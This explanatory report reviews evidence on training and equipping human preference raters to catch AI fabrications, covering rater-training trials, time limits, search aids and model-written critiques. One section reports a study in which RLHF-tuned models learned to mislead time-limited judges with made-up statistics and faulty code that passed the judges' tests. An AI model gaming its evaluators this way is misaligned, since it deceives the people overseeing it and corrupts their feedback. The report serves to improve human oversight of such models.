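The medical trials used small groups and a wide range of courses and outcome measures. Only two of the 14 studies that Vergis and colleagues reviewed calculated how many raters they needed, and one of those recruited too few. In one trial, surgeons who had an intensive course matched the experts 88 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent after a shorter course. That difference would matter to a labelling company, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. Some of the trials that failed to show an improvement may therefore have missed a real one.

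A four-day workshop improved agreement among doctors, and a one-hour session improved accuracy in another trial, so length alone does not explain which courses worked. In the one-hour trial, doctors used a checklist to rate how students took a patient's history and examined the patient. The checklist may have helped because doctors rated explicit actions instead of overall quality.

Doctors may also be harder to retrain than students. *Guidelines*, recommendations on observing medical trainees, explains that supervisors develop personal criteria through years of training and practice, and that rater training can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. The students in most of the successful psychology experiments had no such criteria. This suggests that a general labelling workforce might learn a new standard more easily than the doctors, lawyers and programmers whom developers hire as specialist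 raters. A doctor who has spent years giving patients clear answers may not accept that "I don't know" is sometimes the better reply.

The amount of practice and the delay before testing also differ between studies. Weitz's doctors scored four videos, while Raczynski's raters scored ten essays on each of four qualities. Many psychology experiments tested people on the same day as the training or the day after, but the 2009 trial waited four weeks. Labelling resembles essay marking in that raters judge many short items and can receive feedback after each one, so extensive practice is feasible.

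### A session plan for preference labelling

No published experiment appears to have shown how many practice pairs a rater needs to stop rewarding fabrications. The following plan is roughly the same scale as Raczynski's essay course, and a developer should adjust it after a pilot. It assumes that a rater spends two minutes judging each pair with the usual search tools and half a minute reading the feedback.

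| Stage | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 10 minutes | The trainer presents the ranking of the five answers and the reason for each place |
| Demonstration | 15 minutes | The trainer works through six pairs aloud and looks up the claims in them |
| Practice | 50 minutes | Each rater labels 20 keyed pairs and gets feedback after every one |
| Discussion | 15 minutes | The trainer goes over the pairs that most people got wrong |
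| More practice | 50 minutes | Each rater labels another 20 pairs with feedback |
| Test, the next day | 2 hours | Each rater labels 60 new pairs without feedback |

The training takes two hours and 20 minutes, not counting the test. Remote raters could watch a recording of the demonstration and send questions to a trainer. The company should pay for all of this time, including the test, or raters will have a reason to rush.

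The 40 practice pairs should come from 40 different questions, in the following mix:

| Pair | Number | Right choice |
|---|---|---|
| Confident fabrication and abstention | 8 | Abstention |
| Confident fabrication and hedged answer | 6 | Hedged answer |
| Plain correct answer and abstention | 8 | Plain correct answer |
| Plain correct answer and the same answer with a hedge | 6 | Plain correct answer |
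| Plain correct answer and confident fabrication | 4 | Plain correct answer |
| Hedged correct answer and abstention | 4 | Hedged correct answer |
| Hedged false answer and abstention | 4 | Abstention, unless the standard makes an exception |

The two answers differ in confidence in 36 of these pairs, and the more cautious answer is right in 18 of them. A rater who learned only to prefer hedged answers would therefore score no better than chance, as would one who always chose the more confident answer. In the four pairs where both answers are confident, raters can't rely on tone and have to check the facts.

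Half the correct answers should be as detailed as the fabrications, and each half of the practice should contain the same mix. If fabrications are more common in the exercise than in the raters' normal work, the trainer should tell them so. Otherwise they may be too suspicious when they return to that work, much as Gorman's trained students became too harsh towards a weak manager.

After choosing an answer, the rater marks each factual claim as true, false or "can't tell", and only then sees the feedback. This order allows the feedback to address the particular mistake:

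| What the rater did | Feedback |
|---|---|
| Chose the 1822 answer and marked it true | "Keepers first lit the lamp in 1811. Here is the record, and a search that finds it." |
| Chose the 1822 answer but marked it false | "You spotted the false date. Under our standard, 'I don't know' beats a false date stated as fact." |
| Chose the abstention but marked 1822 "can't tell" | "Right choice. You could also have confirmed that the date is false. Here is how." |
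| Chose the abstention over a correct "1811" | "The record confirms 1811, so the plain answer wins. Sounding sure is not a fault." |
| Chose correctly and marked the claims correctly | "Correct", with a link to the record |

Each message is short to avoid the overload that Cesare and Dickinson suspected, and none contains a general warning about confidence. The feedback also corrects poor reasons for right choices, since a rater who rejects 1822 merely because the answer sounds too confident will reject 1811 next time.

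To find out whether the session works, the developer should randomly assign half the raters to label the same 40 pairs without the explanation, demonstration, discussion or feedback. Those raters can take the full course later. Without this comparison group, the developer could mistake the benefit of practice for the benefit of teaching. The next day's test would contain 24 pairs that measure the fabrication-reward rate, 24 that measure the needless-hedge rate, and 12 with two equally confident answers.

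With 40 raters in each group, the test would yield 960 judgements on fabrications per group. If these were independent, the developer would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of about 6 percentage points from a rate of 65 per cent. If each rater's judgements were slightly correlated, at 0.1, the fall would have to be about 11 points for the same chance of detection. A smaller programme might need to combine the results of several sessions.

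Some invented results show how the developer might interpret the test:

| Group | Fabrication-reward rate | Needless-hedge rate | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 65% | 15% | Comparison group |
| Trained, result A | 45% | 15% | The session worked |
| Trained, result B | 45% | 35% | Raters learned to prefer caution |
| Trained, result C | 64%, with higher agreement | 15% | Raters learned to agree, but not to choose better |

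Results B and C are failures. A less obvious case would be a session after which the fabrication-reward rate fell from 65 to 45 per cent but the needless-hedge rate rose from 15 to 25 per cent. Suppose a quarter of the pairs in normal work contain a fabrication and the rest contain a correct answer. In every 100 pairs, raters would then make 5 fewer errors on the 25 with a fabrication and 7.5 more on the other 75, so the labels would be worse overall. The session would break even only if a third of the pairs contained fabrications.

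A developer might accept that exchange if it thought an invented answer did much more harm than a needless hedge. Before it sees the results, it should decide how many extra hedges it will tolerate, because a large fall in the fabrication-reward rate will make almost any rise in the other figure look acceptable.

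## Trials of rater training on AI outputs

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have trained raters to mark down false, overconfident or badly hedged AI answers and then compared their labels with those of untrained raters. Developers do train their raters, and Coyne quotes accounts from two projects. The InstructGPT researchers answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and researchers on an earlier project gave raters written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Neither account shows how the raters would have labelled without this help.

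The most closely related experiments trained people to make other judgements about AI systems, such as whether a machine wrote a text or which route a simulated vehicle should take. In one, training changed both the preference data and the reward an algorithm learned from it.

### Telling machine-written text from human text

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested whether short courses could help crowd workers recognise text written by GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model. They first asked untrained workers to each read five stories, news articles or recipes and judge whether a person or a machine had written each one. Workers were right 57.9 per cent of the time with texts from the older GPT-2, but only 49.9 per cent of the time with GPT-3, no better than chance.

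Another 1,170 people then took one of three courses before judging the same GPT-3 and human texts:

- **Instructions** told workers to look for repetition and factual errors, and warned them that grammar, spelling and style could mislead.
- **Examples** had workers guess the source of three practice texts. After each guess, they saw the right answer and a short explanation, such as that a story was repetitive and went nowhere.
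- **Comparison** paired each practice text with one from the other source that began with the same prompt, and asked which was the machine's.

Averaging the results over the three kinds of text gives:

| Course | Correct judgements | Machine-written texts caught | All texts called machine-written | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 35% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 37% | 49% |
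| Examples | 55% | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| Comparison | 53% | 50% | 48% | 53% |

Only the examples course significantly improved overall accuracy, and its improvements on stories, news and recipes were not significant individually. People who took the comparison course caught just as many machine-written texts, but largely because they had become more suspicious. Assuming half the texts were machine-written, their false alarm rate on human texts was about 10 percentage points higher than that of untrained people. The examples course also made people much more confident. They said "definitely" 14 points more often, although their accuracy rose by only 5 points.

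Agreement between raters was again a poor guide to accuracy. It was highest among people who judged stories after reading the instructions, and they were right half the time.

The examples course changed what people looked for. Clark and colleagues sorted the reasons given in 150 comments from untrained workers and 150 from workers who had taken the course. References to form, such as spelling or tone, fell from 47 per cent of reasons among untrained workers to 33 per cent among trained ones, while references to content rose from 25 to 50 per cent. Fewer trained workers relied on beliefs about what machines can do. One worker, for example, had ruled out a machine because the text "talked about love which robots know nothing about".

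A short course might persuade raters to pay attention to an answer's claims instead of its polish, but they won't catch a false date by close reading alone.

Detecting machine-written text is also a different task from detecting false statements, since both people and models write true and false sentences. In preference data, both answers usually come from a model, so knowing that a model wrote them does not help a rater choose between them. A story about a pirate can also be obviously machine-written without being false in a way that matters.

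A newer experiment gave participants more practice and found a larger gain. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Half the participants, chosen at random, learned after every pair whether they had been right. No one was told what to look for. The group with feedback improved as the experiment went on and was right 65.1 per cent of the time over 17 scored pairs, compared with 55.4 per cent for the others.

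Feedback also weakened participants' misleading tendency to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one. Without feedback, their odds of being right were about eight times as high when that assumption was true as when it was false. With feedback, the odds were about three times as high, so participants relied on readability less but did not stop. This is probably the closest evidence that raters could learn to put less weight on an assured tone.

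Feedback also corrected overconfidence. Participants who received none did worse than chance when they felt most certain, while those who received it were justified in their certainty. However, Milička and colleagues had told GPT-4o that its passages did not need to be factually correct, so participants could not learn to tell true claims from false ones.

Untrained people are still poor at telling AI writing from human writing. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants judging news texts could not do so for any of six models. Their performance declined after about 30 items, although few people judged that many. A developer might therefore split a long test of its raters into two sittings.

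### Detailed instructions for matching claims

*Investigating Causal Effects of Instructions in Crowdsourced Claim Matching* (2020) reports an experiment in which 204 crowd workers decided whether a fact-checking article addressed the claim in a news headline. The workers could see both texts and did not have to judge whether the claim was true. All of them received basic instructions and passed a comprehension check, and some then saw worked examples, either alone or with an infographic. Everyone judged the same eight pairs, which concerned immigration to the United States.

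| Instructions | Average correct, out of 8 | Agreement (1 is perfect) | Correct on the Tennessee pair | Correct on the hepatitis pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.72 | 0.23 | 37% | 91% |
| With examples | 5.06 | 0.15 | 66% | 84% |
| With examples and infographic | 5.14 | 0.16 | 56% | 76% |

The overall gain was less than half a question and was not statistically significant for either version. Results on individual pairs changed more, in both directions. Examples helped many workers see that two reports about immigration agents and a Tennessee man belonged together, but fewer workers then matched two reports about hepatitis A. Workers can learn a rule from an example that fits one pair but misleads them on another, so a labelling programme should check its results on each type of pair.

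The researchers decided the right answers by discussion and, where they disagreed, by majority vote, so some "errors" may be reasonable differences over what counts as relevant. The workers also earned only 60 cents for about five minutes' work. They had no practice with feedback, which may be the most important part of training.

The paper reports that the longer instructions raised workers' confidence by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale. This result is doubtful. Workers with basic instructions averaged only 1.4, which would mean almost no confidence, and workers given examples were apparently less confident on the pairs that more of them got right. Both oddities would disappear if the survey had numbered its answers in the order the paper lists them, from "extremely confident" down to "not confident at all", but then the longer instructions would have made workers less confident.

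### Training that changed the learned reward

The strongest evidence that training can change preference data comes from a study that used a simple video game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short clips of a delivery vehicle moving around a grid. Reaching the destination added 50 points, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, each move subtracted one or two, and a coin added one. Participants learned these values by playing, but the values were not given to the algorithm that would learn from their choices.

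An algorithm of this kind has to assume some rule by which people choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people follow the rule that the algorithm assumed. They studied two main rules:

- **Partial return** adds up the points earned during each clip.
- **Regret** measures how far the moves in each clip fell short of the best available ones, including where they left the vehicle.

Suppose two clips start five moves from the destination and every move loses a point. In clip A, the vehicle drives three squares away from the destination and picks up a coin worth one point, for a total of −2. In clip B, it drives three squares towards the destination, for a total of −3. A's partial return is one point higher. But A leaves the vehicle eight moves from the destination and B leaves it two, so B is five points better overall and has lower regret.

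The researchers randomly assigned people to learn one of the rules or to a control group that learned only the game. Trained participants worked out scores, learned how to use them to choose between clips, and practised with feedback. Each group of ten people labelled 500 pairs in total. Training in either rule brought people's choices significantly closer to that rule.

Training had a mixed effect on the learned reward. The researchers used each group's labels to estimate the value of everything in the game, then worked out how a vehicle would drive to maximize those values. They called the driving near-optimal if it scored above 0.9, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1. Labels from people trained in regret led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's labels did. Labels from people trained in partial return led to comparatively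 poor driving, even though they had followed their rule.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor result to a known weakness of partial return. If an algorithm mistakenly adds two points to the value of every move, the totals for two three-move clips both rise by six. The difference between them stays the same, so people's choices cannot reveal the mistake. But a move that should lose a point now appears to gain one, so the vehicle can keep gaining points by driving around forever. The researchers included 72 pairs in which one clip ended early, because such pairs can help correct this error. Their result shows that a course can teach raters successfully and still produce a worse reward.

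The experiment has other limits:

- The statistical tests treated the 500 pairs as separate evidence, although only ten people in each group had labelled them.
- Trained participants also saw a differently worded question when they chose, so training was not the only difference between the groups.
- The researchers replaced people who failed checks of attention or understanding. They removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The people who remained may not have been equally able.

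A follow-up tested whether people could apply their training to a different game, with a spaceship and new point values. Those trained in partial return did so. Those trained in regret followed their rule no more consistently than the control group, and they reported more difficulty concentrating. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired them. The control group's choices were also already fairly close to regret, so there was less room for improvement. Even so, labels from both trained groups led to near-optimal play more often than the control group's labels did.

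The same team tried two methods that required no training course. In the first, the screen displayed each clip's score under one of the rules. Nobody told participants to use the scores, but their choices moved significantly towards that rule, and the learned rewards improved. This experiment was larger, with about 40 people in each group. It shows how strongly people respond to information they are shown, but a developer that already knew the true scores would not need raters to supply them.

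The second method changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for some people and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for others. The question about immediate outcomes shifted people slightly but significantly towards partial return. The question about decision-making did not significantly shift people towards regret, but labels from both groups led to better driving than the control group's.

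Rewording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to consider expected results. Answers instead shifted significantly towards regret, which was a different rule in this version. A labelling programme could easily try replacing "Which answer do you prefer?" with "Which answer should a careful user rely on?", but it would also need to check the effect on needless hedging.

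These results do not transfer easily to chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that people who label language model outputs usually compare single answers, where the differences between the study's rules largely disappear. The game also had known point values and a definite method for calculating them, whereas a rater who has learned to prefer abstentions to false dates still has to find out which dates are false.

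### What raters believe about the system

A rater's choice may depend on how capable they think the model is. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated self-driving cars. Before labelling, one group watched a video of a car driving safely, another watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All three groups then chose between the two clips in each of 15 pairs, one showing a fast drive and the other a more cautious one, both legal.

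People who had watched the crash chose caution more often than those who had watched the safe drive. The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 65 per cent of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants and used only the choices they were extremely confident about, so the effect on ordinary labels may differ. The researchers did not train a reward model on these labels.

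They did use theory and a simulation to examine the consequences of mistaken beliefs. Under simplified conditions, they proved that if raters misjudge the value of an action by at most δ, the trained system's expected score falls by no more than δ/(1 − γ), where γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.9, an error of one point could lower the expected score by up to ten points.

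In the simulation, an agent crossed a grid beside a cliff while random errors disturbed some of its moves. At three of the four error rates tested, the agent did best with labels from a simulated rater who knew the true rate. A rater who wrongly assumed that the agent made no errors favoured the short route along the cliff, and the agent often fell off.

Confident answers pose a similar problem, because rewarding a model for stating obscure dates plainly makes sense if it usually gets them right but is risky if it is often guessing. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a system's known limitations and showing them its current behaviour as training proceeds. A labelling company could show raters a representative sample of the model's recent answers with the errors marked. Showing only its worst fabrications would resemble the crash video, and might lead raters to choose an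 abstention over a correct "1811".

### Teaching people to question AI answers

Some recent courses for AI users come closer to the subject of fabrication, but none of them trained raters. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, in which they practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems, starting from suggested prompts, some of which left out essential information.

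Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7 per cent in the control group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, about twice as often as the control group. Their judgements of whether an answer was correct also depended more on whether the prompt was complete, and their final work was modestly better.

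The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, not at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources. An incomplete prompt tends to produce a generic answer, which a pupil can recognise by comparing it with the problem on the desk, but that comparison would not reveal a false date.

False advice can still mislead doctors after longer training. Akhtar (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, registered a trial in which every doctor first learned how language models work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors completed a 20-hour course and then worked through six fictitious cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to receive suggestions containing serious, deliberate errors. Those doctors reasoned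 significantly worse than those who received sound advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial's preprint, gives its aim as testing whether bad advice harms trained doctors' performance. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not measure the benefit of the course, and untrained doctors might have done even worse. It does show that 20 hours of general training, including some on evaluating output, left doctors vulnerable to the kind of error raters need to catch.

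General warnings are a weaker substitute. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested warnings about the risks of using AI for health information. The warnings reduced trust but did not, overall, make people more confident about when to rely on AI. People who knew more about AI gained some confidence, while those who knew less mostly just lost trust. If a labelling company issued such a warning, its least experienced raters might become the most suspicious.

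An alternative is to change the answers people see. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to only the turns where an AI partner was wrong, and acceptance of those turns fell from 59 to 34 per cent. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of the 42 hedged turns were correct. Acceptance then fell by similar amounts on wrong and correct turns, and neither change was statistically significant. People can use accurate hedges well, but the hedges in real preference data are much less reliable than those the researchers placed by hand.

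### When the evidence is in front of the rater

Training had its clearest effect on labels in the delivery game, where people could see everything they needed and had a definite rule to apply. It helped much less when people had to guess who wrote a text, because the passage might contain no reliable clue. This suggests that training works better when the evidence is in front of the rater. However, the experiments also differed in how much practice they offered:

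| Task | Was the evidence in view? | Practice with feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between routes | Yes | Yes | Choices moved significantly towards the rule |
| Matching claims | Yes | None | 4.7 correct out of 8 rose to about 5.1 |
| Spotting GPT-3 text | Only in part | Three examples | 50% correct rose to 55% |
| Spotting GPT-4o text | Only in part | After every pair | 65% correct, against 55% without feedback |

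The claim-matching experiment shows that seeing the evidence is not enough. Its workers could see both texts, but they had an uncertain standard and no practice. Milička's participants improved considerably with practice, even though the clues were subtle. AI prose contains some traces of its origin, which feedback can teach people to notice. But the crowd workers in Hosking's study had to look beyond the text to find factual errors, and they missed most of them.

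A developer could separate the effects of evidence and training by assigning its raters at random to four groups:

| | Ordinary labelling screen | Screen that also displays the record giving 1811 |
|---|---|---|
| **No training** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Training in the standard** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

If raters mainly fail to recognise fabrications, Group 2 should do much better than Group 1, and training alone should help Group 3 very little. If they recognise fabrications but like them anyway, Group 2 should do little better than Group 1, while both trained groups should improve. The test should also include correct answers with their supporting records, so that raters cannot succeed by assuming that any answer shown with a record is false.

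## Giving raters the means to check answers

The record that gives 1811 does not normally appear on a rater's screen. Raters have to find that record themselves, in the time the company allows, before they can apply the standard. RLHF can make their task harder, because it can teach a model to make errors that people fail to notice.

### How tuning changes the errors raters see

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, had people judge models' work before and after RLHF. They used two tasks:

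| | Reading | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| What the model did | Chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, and argued for its choice | Wrote a program to solve a set problem |
| Who judged it | 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students | 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering |
| Time limit | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Gold label | The answer that three to five people had chosen with no time limit | Whether the program passed all its tests, 34 on average |

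For reading, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on judgements from people with no time limit, the other on votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, which imitated the quick checks people had made in a pilot.

After RLHF, the judges approved more of the models' work, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. They also approved far more of the work that was wrong:

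| Task and reward | Wrong work approved before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | 59% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 50% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 62% |

The paper's summary gives rises of 24 and 18 per cent, which are percentage points. The relative increases are much larger.

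Showing raters the evidence helps only if they have time to use it. The judges could see the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read. They had three minutes, and they used all of it both before and after RLHF. They also had an incentive to be accurate, since a correct decision about a reading question earned them $3 and a wrong one $1.50.

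RLHF also changed the kinds of errors the models made. The original reading model's arguments sometimes included irrelevant, made-up quotations or switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and included plausible but made-up statistics. Programs written before RLHF usually failed the first test a judge wrote, but some faulty programs written after it passed every test the judges wrote, even though the model had no access to those tests.

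A rater trained on the original model's mistakes would have learned to look for contradictions, stray quotations and code that crashes, but the tuned model made fewer of these mistakes. Wen and colleagues did not test such training, but their results suggest that a list of warning signs can become obsolete with each new model. Looking up a date should remain useful for longer, because it doesn't depend on how the false answer is written.

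Giving raters unlimited time may not prevent the problem either, since one of the reward models for the reading task was trained on untimed judgements. However, those judgements were of arguments written by humans and GPT-4, so the training data didn't include the tuned model's own errors. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models misled judges far less often. The study used small models from 2023 and asked judges whether each output was correct, not which of two was better, so the size of the effect could differ in current preference labelling.

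### Time limits and questions outside a rater's knowledge

Some commercial raters have had no more time than Wen's judges. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a 2023 Bloomberg report that people rating Bard, then Google's chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (casilli.fr, 2025) quotes a Guardian report about a rater of Google's Gemini models whose limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. In those 15 minutes, she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, sometimes longer.

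If such a task has two responses, reading them takes about four minutes. At three minutes per check, a rater can check three claims in the remaining 11 minutes, with a little time left to choose between the responses. A 500-word answer can easily contain 20 claims.

Google's raters also could no longer skip questions they did not understand. Android Authority, citing a December 2024 TechCrunch report, quotes the old and new versions of the rule used by GlobalLogic, a Google contractor. The old rule was to skip a task if the rater lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new rule was to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" and to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand".

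Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (2024) reports Google's reply that these ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, and that people without the relevant expertise can still give feedback on matters such as formatting. Using such raters is reasonable if they rate formatting and truth separately, but a preference label combines both in a single judgment. A rater who understands the prose of the 1822 answer but knows nothing about lighthouses could follow the new rule faithfully and still reward a fabrication.

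Published accounts of OpenAI's current process contain little about checking. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique a set of answers. Their guide calls for accurate help in a clear, natural and suitably warm style. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that companies working for OpenAI bar raters from using AI tools and have dismissed some who did. Reviewers treat finishing very quickly as one sign of cheating. Under such a rule, any AI assistance for raters would have to come from the developer.

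### More time, search results and citations

The most useful evidence on checking aids comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which people recruited online judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Everyone could search the web. Some also saw parts of the output of an AI assistant that had searched for evidence, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and given a verdict.

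Unaided raters were right 69.3 per cent of the time on the 280 sentences about which the assistant was least confident. Raters who saw the assistant's search results and the quotations it chose, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3 per cent of the time. Showing raters the search results alone made no significant difference. The quotations helped when the assistant's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

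Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did very well when the assistant was right, reaching as much as 86 per cent, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall, they did not improve significantly. For the Bell Rock question, the safer aid would therefore be a quoted line from a lighthouse record, without a verdict that the 1822 answer is false.

When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy across all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. Quotations no longer significantly helped raters on the difficult sentences, and showing the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate.

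The researchers attribute the improvement to practice, which would suggest that training can help. But the raters also slowed down, from about 25 ratings an hour in the first round to 13 in the last, averaged over four experiments, some of which included aids. The extra time and changes in who took part may each explain some of the improvement. To isolate the effect of time, a study could randomly assign raters to different time limits and give them all the same practice.

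A developer could also require raters to cite a source for each judgement. Hosking's crowd workers were told to search but still missed most factual errors, so requiring proof of a search might work better than just telling raters to search. None of these studies tested such a rule. Citations inside the answers can mislead people. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024), 104 people rated an AI system as more trustworthy when its answer included reference numbers, although about half of the answer contradicted the source.

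A citation rule would need to cover claims that no source mentions. A rater can refute "1822" by quoting a record that gives 1811. But no source says that storms did *not* twice delay the lighting of the lamp, so a rater who must always supply a link might accept that detail. The form should also let raters note what they searched for and failed to find.

### Experts, separate claims and highlighted passages

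Domain experts help most when the evidence is hard to understand. Almost anyone can look up when a lighthouse opened, but a rater who finds three studies of a drug may need medical training to tell which applies to the patient in the question.

Experts can still miss a model's mistakes. Wen's programming judges could write and run their own tests, but they approved nearly half of the tuned model's faulty programs. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts on teaching reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct assessments.

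Experts are also expensive. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* shows that platforms advertised $24 to $300 an hour in December 2026 for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. A developer would do better to save experts for questions that general raters have failed to settle.

Splitting an answer into claims gives a general rater something definite to look up. Jain's raters judged one sentence at a time, partly because that made reliable gold labels easier to collect. In the 1822 answer, the year is the claim that matters most. If a record shows that the year is wrong, the rater can stop checking, because the answer would be wrong even if everything it said about the storms were true.

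The benefit may disappear if a model fills in the verdicts. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested a system in which Google's Gemini divided each task into subtasks, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. Across all eight datasets, the majority answer of three raters was right 64.5 per cent of the time with this aid and 62.5 per cent without it. But on questions that Gemini got wrong on its own, the aid lowered accuracy from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent.

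Splitting an answer into separate facts can also hide errors in reasoning. Wen's tuned reading model sometimes drew a false conclusion about cause and effect in an argument that otherwise seemed coherent. A rater who had confirmed each fact separately might approve the whole answer, so the list of items to check should include the conclusion.

Highlighting doubtful passages is quicker for raters, but the evidence so far concerns how people feel about it. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), 208 people across two experiments saw AI answers beside a source. When colours from red to green showed how well each phrase matched the source, people said the answer was easier to check. They also trusted the system more, although about half of the answer in the first experiment was false. Perhaps they credited it for marking its own errors. The study did not measure whether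 highlighting helped people find more errors.

The researchers had also written the scores by hand, so the colours were reliable. A real system would need a source to compare with the 1822 answer, and if it found one, it could show the rater the relevant line. Without a source, it might colour the false date green, which would give the rater less reason to check it than if it had no colour.

### Critiques written by a model

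A critique goes further than a highlight by explaining what is wrong with an answer. Saunders and colleagues studied model-written critiques in 2022, and OpenAI followed in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code. According to Jain, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

AI critiques have since become much better. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged whether 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and related journals were correct, important and backed by evidence. A reviewer built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met all three criteria 60.0 per cent of the time, against 48.2 per cent for each paper's best-rated human reviewer. AI reviewers also found problems that no human had raised. But they repeated one another more than human reviewers did, so agreement among several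 AI critiques may be little stronger evidence than a single critique.

AI critiques still contain fabrications and misreadings. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at a large AI conference. Respondents praised the reviews for finding technical mistakes that people had overlooked, but complained of factual errors, misreadings and excessive length. A critique that wrongly disputes the correct answer "1811" could lead a rater to prefer an abstention.

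A critic may also share the raters' tendency to favour detailed answers. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws and favoured specific, openly described procedures even when those features contained the flaw. Research proposals are harder to judge than dates, and a critic with a search tool could look up the Bell Rock. But a critic that works only from the text might also favour an answer because it includes "14 October".

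Raters tend to follow a model's suggestions even when they are wrong. In another part of Shi's study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers to each question, with a short rationale for each. The suggestions appeared in random order, without Sonnet's preferred answer marked. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, the accuracy of groups of three raters fell from 36.7 per cent without the suggestions to 20.6 per cent with them. On questions that Sonnet got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points, so overall accuracy barely changed.

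Accuracy fell most, by 26.3 points, on a set of factual questions for which Sonnet wrote its suggestions without a search tool. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions without isolating the effect of the aids, so other differences may have contributed. Still, the pattern matches Jain's result, and it is a particular danger for preference data. If the model that helps raters resembles the model in training, it will tend to make the same mistakes, which are the ones developers most need people to catch.

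Researchers at two AI companies had foreseen the problem. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. Wang, Stevens and colleagues at Meta observed in *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (2024) that raters who rely too heavily on a model's answers deprive the next model of useful human feedback.

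A shared critique may also reduce the independence that makes a majority vote worthwhile. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are far too few to establish an effect, but a developer could easily check whether its own raters' scores narrow in the same way.

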